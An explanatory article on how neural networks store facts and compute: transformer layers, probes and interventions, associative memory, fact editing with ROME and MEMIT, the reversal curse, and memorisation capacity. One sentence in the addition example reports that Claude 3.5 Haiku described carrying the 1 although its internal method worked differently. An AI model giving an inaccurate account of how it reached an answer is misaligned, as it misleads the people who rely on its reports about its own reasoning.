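# Memory, computation and logic in deep learning: how neural networks store what they learn, work at run time and generalise

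## The classical distinctions and the parts of a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are correct more often. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds networks with many layers, including today's language models. A language model can name the capital of France and add 36 and 59. A conventional computer would use separate parts for these tasks, with a database to store the fact and an arithmetic circuit to do the sum. The language model uses one set of weights for both, and no programmer wrote an entry for Paris or a routine for addition. People still describe these systems using the older terms memory, computation and logic, which sometimes fit but sometimes imply things about a network that are only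 true of a conventional computer.

Memory is a state that a system writes, keeps and reads later. Computation is applying successive operations to an input to produce an output. Logic consists of rules that apply to statements because of their form. For example, "Q" follows from "if P then Q" and "P", whether P is about the weather or the price of bonds.

### The stored-program computer

The textbook version of these distinctions dates from 1945, when the mathematician John von Neumann wrote up the design of a machine called EDVAC. Much of the design was the work of the engineers John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert. Its memory is a long row of numbered cells, and a cell's number is its address. Its processor contains an arithmetic unit and a control unit. A program is a list of instructions that the control unit carries out one at a time. Suppose cell 200 holds 36 and cell 201 holds 59. One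 instruction copies the content of cell 200 into the processor, the next adds the content of cell 201, and a third stores the result, 95, in cell 202, where it stays until another instruction overwrites it.

Instructions are also numbers and are stored in the same memory as the data, so a computer can load a new program the way it loads a photograph. The content of a memory cell becomes an instruction only when the control unit fetches it as one. The circuits implement the logic. An AND gate outputs 1 exactly when both of its inputs are 1, and the addition instruction works the same way on ages, prices and pixel values.

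*Challenging the Intuition about Memory and Computation in Theories of Cognition* (Kerdels and Peters, 2019) describes a computer's memory as a buffer between transformations rather than a container. A processor has only a few circuits and reuses them, so something must hold each result until a later operation uses it. With that buffer, a small processor can imitate a far larger machine that has dedicated hardware for every step of the program. Kerdels and Peters were challenging theories of the mind, and they argue that in a nervous system the transformations connect to each other directly. They add that neurons keep changing how they encode signals, so a stored pattern might be unreadable by the time it was retrieved. This concern about changing codes applies poorly to a language model, whose weights normally stay fixed while it runs. The argument about direct connections fits better, since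 each layer of a network feeds the next and no instruction fetches anything from a numbered memory cell.

### Storing instead of computing

Even on a conventional computer, storage and computation can replace each other. For example, two whole numbers from 0 to 99 can form 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, so a programmer can compute every product in advance and store the results in a table to look up instead of multiplying. A short procedure can do the same job with far less storage. Other methods fall in between. An old one uses the fact that the product of two numbers equals a quarter of the square of their sum minus a quarter of the square of their difference, so it needs only a table of quarter-squares for the numbers 0 to 198. Each entry can be rounded down because the rounding errors cancel.

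| Method | Numbers stored | Work for 47 × 86 = 4042 |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 10,000 | one lookup |
| Quarter-squares | 199 | a sum, a difference, two lookups (4422 and 380), a subtraction |
| School multiplication | 100 (the one-digit table) | four lookups (42, 24, 56, 32), shifts, three additions |
| Repeated addition | none | 86 additions of 47, starting from zero |

School multiplication, which most people would call computing, uses a memorised times table. All four methods return the same 10,000 products, so someone who only types in pairs and checks the answers cannot tell which one is running.

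For three-digit numbers, the full table needs a million entries, while the school method still needs only 100 but makes nine lookups per product instead of four. Damage also affects the methods differently. Corrupting one entry of the full table makes one product wrong, whereas corrupting the entry for 7 × 6 in the one-digit table affects all 361 products whose first number contains a 7 and whose second contains a 6. The pattern of errors is therefore good evidence of what is stored and what is worked out, and researchers use this kind of evidence when they study networks.

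### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a special character. In "The capital of France is", each word is roughly one token.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking up the token's row in a table. (This is one of the few places where a transformer does use something like an address.) From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. The term comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who put its length at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, 96 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Each block holds an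 attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and each layer adds its output to the stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, a block turns the stream $h$ into $h_{\text{new}}$ like this:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{FeedForward}(h')$$

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the layer computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every position up to and including that one. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to mix the value vectors of those positions. So at the word "is", an attention layer can bring in information from the position of "France", which is why people often describe attention as a way of reading memory. Each attention layer has many heads that do this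 in parallel.

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. It computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here the matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a larger number of units, typically four times as many. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ is applied to the result (in the original design it sets negative values to zero), and $W_2$ maps it back to the width of the stream. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) assign routing mainly to attention and say that feed-forward layers often transform features and retrieve facts. Researchers commonly treat these layers as an associative memory, which retrieves a value when the input resembles a stored key, whereas a computer's memory needs an address. Newer models alter both kinds of layer but keep the same basic plan.

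After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. If the pass gives "Paris" the highest probability, the program running the model usually appends "Paris" to the text and starts the next pass.

The weights are the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and those that produce the queries, keys and values. The activations are everything the network computes for a particular text, including the stream. During training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and every weight changes slightly in the direction that reduces the error. While the model runs after training, the weights normally stay fixed. A transformer therefore has two things that could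 be called memory. Parametric memory is information that training stored in the weights, and run-time memory consists of information in the activations, which usually lasts only while the model processes the current text.

The residual stream is a kind of memory within a single pass. Elhage and colleagues note that what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some units do this. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the individual numbers in the vector have no fixed meaning of the kind that cell 200 has. Information lies along directions that may involve all of the numbers.

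A forward pass also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps the model can compute before it outputs a token. One way around this limit is chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps as tokens and later passes process them along with the rest of the text.

### Three tests

Whether a network has a memory is too vague a question to settle, because almost anything has one if "memory" is defined broadly. Three narrower tests are more useful.

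Two functions are separable if someone can remove or enlarge one without changing the other. A computer's memory and arithmetic are separable, because doubling the memory doesn't change how the computer adds. A language model would meet the same test if someone could remove its knowledge of geography without changing its arithmetic.

Addressability is whether someone can read or change one item on its own. For example, overwriting cell 200 in computer memory doesn't change cell 201. Whether something is addressable depends on what counts as an item. The product 47 × 86 has its own entry in the full multiplication table but no entry in the school method.

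An operation is content-independent if it works the same way whatever its inputs are about. A computer's addition instruction has this property. A system that added prices correctly but made mistakes when adding ages would lack it.

A system can do well on one test and badly on another. The full multiplication table is addressable, because each product can be changed separately, but it contains no rule for computing products outside the table, such as 100 × 100. The school method can compute that product because it has the rule, but nobody can change a single product in it without changing others.

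### Probes and interventions

Different internal methods can produce identical answers, so applying these tests to a network usually requires looking inside it. Researchers do this in two main ways.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. To find out whether a layer carries the information that a text is about France, a researcher runs the network on many texts, records the activations $h$ at that layer, labels each text by hand, and trains a simple function, often $Wh + b$, to predict the labels. If the probe does well on texts it was not trained on, the information can be extracted from that layer.

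A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says early work largely assumed that the network did use what a probe found. Some information is left over from earlier processing and has no effect on later layers. Some probes detect a correlate, such as how common a word is, instead of the grammatical category they were meant to find. A probe may also compute the result itself. Suppose a layer holds 36 in one unit and 59 in another. A linear probe for the sum gives both units a weight of 1 and reports 95, although the network may never have added the two numbers. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, show formally that a probe can find unused information, using a small network in which that information has no causal role by construction.

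Controls help somewhat. One is to train the same probe on random labels and compare its performance with that on the real labels, which guards against a probe flexible enough to learn anything. This cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes should be used only to generate hypotheses. Barez and colleagues largely agree, but they accept that a probe can be good enough when the goal is only detection.

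In an intervention, a researcher changes a weight or an activation inside the network and observes the output. Geiger and colleagues explain the method on a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that some site in the network holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and saves the activations at that site, then runs it on 1, 2 and 3 and replaces the activations there with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it stays at 6, the output does not depend on that site, at least for this pair of inputs. An output of 15 would suggest that the site already carries the sum of all three numbers. A single match could be luck, so the prediction has to hold across all pairs of inputs.

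A researcher can also use a probe to choose what to remove. If $w$ is the direction the probe found, subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

leaves activations from which that probe can no longer extract anything. If the network then gets worse at its task, the information probably mattered. Belinkov reports mixed results from experiments that tie probes to interventions: one group concluded that probes can find features the model uses, another that they do not always do so.

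Interventions can also mislead. The replacement values may come from another input, an average over many inputs, zeros or a run on a noisy input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of corruption method and measure of success can lead to quite different conclusions about which parts matter. A null result is also weak evidence that a part doesn't matter, because a network often has a second route to the same answer. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, the parts that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour together typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in it.

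A prompt similar to the France question shows what an intervention adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Inside the model they found activity that corresponds to Texas, which the prompt never mentions. A probe might have shown this too. They then suppressed the Texas activity and put in activity for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which shows that its answer depends on the intermediate state. Their method works through a simplified copy of the model and gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the swap is good evidence about this prompt but much weaker evidence about prompts in general.

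The sum 36 + 59 looks like pure calculation, whereas the capital example looks like pure recall. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the sum along two parallel paths. One works at low precision, adding something near 36 to something near 60 and arriving near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using what Lindsey and colleagues call a "lookup table" feature, which responds to a 6 and a 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. Together the paths give 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, contrasts this with two obvious guesses, that the model has memorised a huge addition table or that it uses the carrying method taught in school. The researchers found neither. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, which is a good reason not to treat a model's account of its own methods as evidence.

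The procedure therefore contains a small memorised table, much as in school multiplication. To map the table, the researchers recorded the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The same lookup feature turned up in text with no plus sign, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication follows from the volume number and the year the journal began. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is some evidence of content independence, at least for the last digit. The researchers leave to future work the question of how a citation triggers addition.

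## How weights hold facts

A neural network can store a table without numbered cells. Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps its table of last digits and its list of capitals in matrices of weights. A matrix can only multiply a vector, but that is enough to make a memory. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each published the basic design, the linear associative memory, in 1972, and a good deal of research on how language models store facts starts from it.

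### A memory in one matrix

The memory holds pairs of vectors. Presenting a key $k_i$ should return its value $v_i$. Multiplying the value (as a column) by the key (as a row) gives a matrix, and the memory is the sum of these matrices over all pairs:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

To read it, multiply $W$ by a key:

$$W k_j = v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

If the key has length 1, the term before the sum is exactly the stored value. The sum is interference from the other stored values, each added in proportion to the overlap between its key and the key presented.

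Suppose the key for France is (1, 0), the key for Britain is (0.6, 0.8), and the value is a single number, +1 for driving on the right and -1 for driving on the left. Then $W$ = (1, 0) - (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, -0.8). Reading with France's key returns 0.4 instead of 1, because the two keys overlap by 0.6 and Britain's value therefore adds -0.6. Reading with Britain's key returns -0.4 instead of -1. Both signs are still right, but the magnitudes have fallen from 1 to 0.4.

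A better matrix for these two keys is (1, -2), which returns exactly +1 for France and -1 for Britain. In general, if the keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values are the columns of $V$, the matrix with the smallest squared error is $W = VK^+$, where $K^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $K$. It makes no errors as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others, which in two dimensions is possible for at most two keys. However, its weights are larger, so a small disturbance in the key changes the answer more.

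Gradient descent does something close to adding up pairs like this. When a layer computes $y = Wx$, each training step on an example changes $W$ by a column of corrections times the input as a row. After training, $W$ is its starting value plus the sum of these products. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to write any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a function of its training examples. The stored values are corrections to past errors, though, and a fact that appears in a thousand documents is spread over thousands of corrections.

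### Superposition

Interference is weaker in many dimensions than in two. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.03 for a vector of 1,024 numbers. The interference from different pairs also varies in sign and partly cancels. With 100 stored pairs whose values are +1 or -1, the total interference is typically about 0.3, and the sign comes out wrong less than once in a thousand readings. With 1,000 pairs it is about 1, and roughly one reading in six has the wrong sign. Each added pair makes the memory less reliable, but it has no fixed limit at which it is full, as a row of cells does.

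A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions that are mutually at right angles. If the directions can overlap by up to 1/32, known arrangements fit more than 500,000. Superposition means using this extra room to store more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly.

Storing more features than there are dimensions works best when few features are active at once. For example, a plane can hold three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of -0.5. If one feature is active, measuring along the three directions gives 1, -0.5 and -0.5, and a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero turns these into 1, 0 and 0. If two are active, the result is 0.5 for each of them and 0 for the third. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every result is 0. A network can therefore store more features if they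 rarely occur together, but it makes errors when they do. This kind of storage also makes networks harder for researchers to study, because one unit can respond to several unrelated things and a change along one direction also affects features whose directions overlap with it.

### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

The feed-forward layer of a transformer, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, looks very similar once it is written out unit by unit. Call row $i$ of $W_1$ the key $k_i$ and column $i$ of $W_2$ the value $v_i$. Then the layer computes

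$$\sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h + b_{1,i})\, v_i + b_2$$

Each unit compares the stream with its key and adds its value in proportion to the match. Unlike the linear memory, this one applies $\sigma$, which suppresses units that match poorly and so removes some of the interference.

The algebra does not determine what the keys and values contain. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 units in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. For example, a key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Patterns in the wording dominated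 up to layer 9, and patterns of meaning became more common in the layers above.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the example that most strongly activated the key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to about 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance but still a small minority of units. In one clear case, a key in layer 15 responds to phrases like "owing in large" and its value promotes "part".

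A feed-forward layer usually returns a blend that matches none of its entries, unlike a database query, which returns a stored row. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, so hundreds of memories contribute to every output. In at least 68% of cases, no single unit had the same top prediction as the whole layer.

The key-value reading of single units has held up fairly well. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the layer's own units with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to pull apart overlapping features, and reports that the units are nearly as interpretable.

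### From "France" to "Paris"

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed how a model recalls a fact about a subject. In "The capital of France is", the early layers turn the vector at "France" into one that identifies the country. For a longer name such as "Space Needle", attention collects the pieces at the name's last token. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the stack use this vector to add properties of the subject to the stream. Attention in higher layers then copies the information to the last position, "is", where the model predicts "Paris".

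Word order matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "France's capital is", the layers at "France" have no access to the word "capital", so they can't select the property that the prompt is about. The information they add has to be useful for many possible continuations, and later layers have to pick out the capital from it.

The main evidence for this route comes from causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes the right answer, "Seattle", less likely. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved activation. The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability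 in the second.

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward layers contributed at most 6.6 points and attention at most 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, which fits the idea that it does the copying.

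### Rewriting a fact

If a feed-forward layer is an associative memory, it should be possible to write to it. Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test this. It treats $W_2$ in one middle layer as a linear memory. This differs from the unit-by-unit view of Geva and colleagues, because the key $k_*$ is now the activity of all the units together when the layer processes the last token of the subject. The new value $v_*$ is an output that makes the model give the new answer. Gradient descent finds it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a". The edit is then a single formula:

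$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C = KK^\top$ summarises the keys already in use and is included to limit changes to other memories. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

In the driving example, if France switches to driving on the left, its reading from the exact memory (1, -2) must change by -2. Adding that change along France's own key gives (-1, -2), which returns -1 for France but shifts Britain from -1 to -2.2. Using $C^{-1}$ changes the memory along (1, -0.75) instead, a direction that has no overlap with Britain's key because 0.6 - 0.6 = 0. The new memory is (-1, -0.5), which returns -1 for both countries. When there are more keys than dimensions, no direction avoids all of them, and the formula can only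 minimise the total disturbance.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues wrote CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rephrasings and related subjects. On 7,500 of them, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For related subjects, whose answers should not change, the model still favoured the right answer 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new statement) also changed the target almost every time, but lowered the figure for related subjects to 40.4%. An edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field did more than replace one word, since the model then wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

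### Where the fact is and where to change it

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored. If tracing does find where a model stores a fact, an edit should work better at layers where the tracing effect for that fact is large. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already completed correctly.

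Hase and colleagues found that a stronger causal tracing effect at a layer did not make an edit there more likely to succeed. At layer 6, the usual place for a ROME edit in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was -0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, yet edits within that range still worked. The researchers also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to help, but across all their variants tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

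Their suggested explanation is that a strong enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can override what other layers contributed. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any given fact. If so, tracing still measures where activations carry the information during a pass, but a successful edit doesn't prove that the old fact was in the matrix that changed. A computer uses the same address to read a memory cell and to overwrite it, whereas in GPT-J, at least for short English prompts, the place where tracing finds a fact can differ from the place where an edit changes it.

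### What edits fail to change

Changing one fact changes others. If the Space Needle moved to Paris, it would also be in France, and most people around it would speak French. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues called these ripple effects and found that editing methods did not produce them consistently. In a database that stores the tower's city and the city's country in separate tables, one change is enough, because each query derives the country from the city.

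Later tests found that edits often fail even on the edited fact itself. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used edits to correct models' wrong answers, then scored the new answers as an ordinary question-answering test would. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%, but they measured an average of 38.5% across methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. Much of the gap came from the older scoring method, which fed the model the correct answer token by token and cut the output off at the right length. ROME reached 58.5%, while GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, reached 1.2%. These figures are for one edit at a time. After 1,000 successive edits, average success was around 10%.

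Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tried negation. They edited a model so that it completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French", and then gave it the same sentence ending in "is not". It should no longer say "English". They ran nine editing methods on four datasets. These are the results for MEMIT, which spreads many edits over several layers, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

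| Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. The 6.2% error rate in the last row is low, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. In the other rows, the edit behaves like a link from the name "Darrieux" to the word "English" that is mostly unaffected by the words between them. Similarly, after an edit with "is not English", the model still tended to answer "English" when the prompt ended in "is". A true-or-false version of the test supports this reading. With MEMIT on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 93.4% of exact answers on Multi-CounterFact were right, but only 37.3% of true-or-false judgements about the same edited statements were.

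In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three recent model-editing methods by offering the model its old answer and the new one side by side. The models picked the new answer far less often than the usual scores suggest. After edits with RLEdit, the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as likely as the old one when the model wrote freely, but the model did not keep this preference in multiple choice. Gu and colleagues also found that repeated edits leave residues that make later changes harder to reverse.

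Other results are more encouraging. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports no observable loss of general ability on six benchmarks after editing with a version of MEMIT. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) argues that plain fine-tuning got an undeserved bad reputation because earlier comparisons trained on each new fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next. Fine-tuning is competitive with specialised editors when it goes through all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as normal training does. If that holds up, updating facts depends less on finding the right matrix than the early work implied.

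### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as that a named person composed a certain piece of music. The models could give the description when prompted with the name, but not the name when prompted with the description. They called this failure the reversal curse. The same models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the problem lies in what the models store in their weights during training.

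Whether one statement is the reversal of another depends on meaning as well as grammar. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines a reversal using a relation and its proper inverse. "Tom's mother is Mary" supports "Mary's child is Tom" but not "Mary's mother is Tom", so a model is correct if it doesn't simply swap the names.

A linear associative memory is also one-way. If $W = vk^\top$, presenting $k$ returns $v$, but presenting $v$ returns $v\,(k \cdot v)$, which is close to zero when the two vectors are nearly orthogonal. Multiplying by the transpose, $W^\top v$, would return $k$, but a forward pass never uses the matrix in that direction. Meng and colleagues noticed the same limitation with ROME, where changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. A database doesn't have this limitation, because a program can search either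 column.

A transformer has more than one matrix, and the current explanation attributes reversal failures mostly to training. If all the training text mentions the name before the description, a model trained on next-token prediction gets no practice at predicting the name from the description. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) distinguished this explanation from the alternative that models fail to grasp what an inverse relation is. In controlled data, the order of the text caused the failures, and training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

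The reversal curse is real but avoidable. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, are less prone to it because they are trained in both directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that predict from left to right. The curse may not show at all for famous facts, since they tend to appear online in both orders, but a model may still fail to reverse a rare fact that appears in only one.

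### Stored but not retrievable

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed in 2023 that a model can memorise a sentence and still be unable to answer a question about it. They invented a large population, wrote a short biography of each person, and trained models from scratch on the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked them about the other half.

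When the training data contained only one version of each person's biography, the models could reproduce the text but failed almost completely on the questions. More training on question answering did not fix this. When the data contained several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, the models answered well about people whose questions were not in the training data.

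Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out what had changed. With varied biographies, a simple probe could read a person's attributes from the activations at the person's name. With a single wording it mostly couldn't, and an attribute became readable only after the words that normally came before it. In associative-memory terms, the two kinds of training produce different keys. If a birthplace always follows the same birth date in the same sentence, that whole passage can act as the key, which a question doesn't contain. If the wording keeps changing, only the name reliably predicts the birthplace. The models were small and the people were artificial, but the result makes a wrong answer hard to interpret, because the weights may lack the fact or may hold it under a key that the question doesn't match.

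### Which items are addressable

The link from one subject to one continuation is almost addressable. A suitable prompt retrieves it, and changing a single matrix can overwrite it while leaving most related subjects as they were. The address is only approximate, because the key has to resemble the original and overwriting the link slightly shifts its neighbours.

A single fact bears on many questions. The fact that Paris is the capital of France should also determine how a system answers which country Paris is the capital of, whether Lyon is the capital of France, and which country's capital contains the Louvre. When the fact needs correcting, a program that looks up all these answers in the same record needs only one change. A language model may need a separate edit, or separate training text, for each answer, and nobody has a reliable way to list which answers need one.

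In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "explicit memory" for a store with its own controllable mechanism for writing, finding and updating entries. Ordinary trained weights have no such mechanism. The researchers accept that these weights encode knowledge but leave them out of the survey. No command can list the facts in a weight matrix or confirm that a given fact is absent. The number of facts is also unclear, because the same units contribute to many answers.

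## How much the weights can hold

Researchers can measure how many bits of information a model holds about its training data, even without a list of facts. Picking one of two equally likely options takes 1 bit, and picking one of 1,024 takes 10.

### Memorisation as compression

A language model can compress text. If it assigns probability $p$ to the next token, a suitable code can write that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better-predicted tokens take fewer bits. The code length $L(x)$ of a text $x$ is the total number of bits for its tokens. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) uses code length to define memorisation. A model has memorised a text to the extent that the text compresses better with the model than without it.

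Most of that saving can come from knowing the language. Take the sentence "The code for the back gate is 482917." Plain storage at 8 bits per character takes 296 bits. A model that knows English but has never seen this sentence might need 60, of which 40 go on the words and 20 on six unpredictable digits. A model trained on the sentence might need 42. It saves 254 bits in total, but general knowledge of English accounts for 236 of them. Morris and colleagues call the other 18 bits unintended memorisation. In practice it comes from comparing the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the general pattern:

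$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(x) - \min\big(L_{\text{ref}}(x),\, L_{\text{model}}(x)\big)$$

If the trained model compresses a text no better than the reference does, the measured memorisation of that text is zero. For ordinary text, the measurement depends on the reference, because a poor one makes common English look memorised.

### Filling a model with random data

Random data has no general pattern to learn, so a model can only learn it by memorising it. For example, a sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to encode, and a model that can encode it in fewer bits must have memorised something about that sequence.

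Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models, with at most about 20 million weights, on larger and larger sets of random sequences. Total memorisation rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per weight (usually quoted as bits per parameter). At that rate, a model with a million weights can hold about 5,100 sequences of 704 bits. If it trains on 10,000 such sequences, it still holds 3.6 million bits, or about half of each sequence on average.

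Doubling the weights' precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the measured capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so training evidently leaves most of the extra bits unused.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights would hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Such a model may train on roughly 7 terabytes of text, about 2,000 times as much. Even if that text were compressed to an eighth of its size, it would exceed the model's capacity about 240 times over. This estimate extrapolates from models at least 400 times smaller, but even if it were off by a factor of two or three, the model could not hold a copy of its training data. It can still hold particular passages word for word, because capacity limits only the total amount stored.

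The number of bits stored per weight varies with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels instead of random sequences. Capacity again grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but at 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a finished model, and found 2.00 bits per adapter weight on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. This is a lower bound, partly because of how the measure treats incomplete learning. On a smaller Qwen model, training cut the code length of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, which means the adapter had learned the overall statistics of random tokens. On the largest dataset, no training sequence's code length fell below 704 bits, so the measured memorisation was zero.

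### Two bits per weight for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured something closer to knowledge. They used the same kind of invented biographies as in their work on retrieval, and counted the information in the facts instead of the text. Each person has a birth date (67,200 possibilities), a birth city (200), a university (300), a major (100), an employer (263) and one of two pronouns. The employer determines the city of work, which therefore adds nothing. Taking logarithms gives

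$$16.0 + 7.6 + 8.2 + 6.6 + 8.0 + 1 \approx 48 \text{ bits}$$

per person, plus a few for the name. From a trained model's accuracy, they then calculated the minimum number of bits that the model must hold.

After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different wordings, models stored about 2 bits per weight across a wide range of sizes and shapes. At that rate, a model with 100 million weights could hold the facts about a little under 4 million of these people. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to 1 bit per weight. Models with no feed-forward layers also came close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures, so a transformer can also store facts outside those layers.

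The 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures measure different things, so the same model could score 2 on one measure and 3.6 on the other. Morris and colleagues count everything that helps to reproduce an exact sequence. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, so remembering which of 50 sentence patterns introduced somebody's birthday doesn't add to their total. Their figure is also a minimum derived from accuracy, while Morris and colleagues calculate theirs directly from code lengths.

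In the same experiments, rounding the finished weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. Junk text in the training data also reduced capacity. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Putting a marker such as a website's name in front of the useful text cut the twentyfold loss to twofold.

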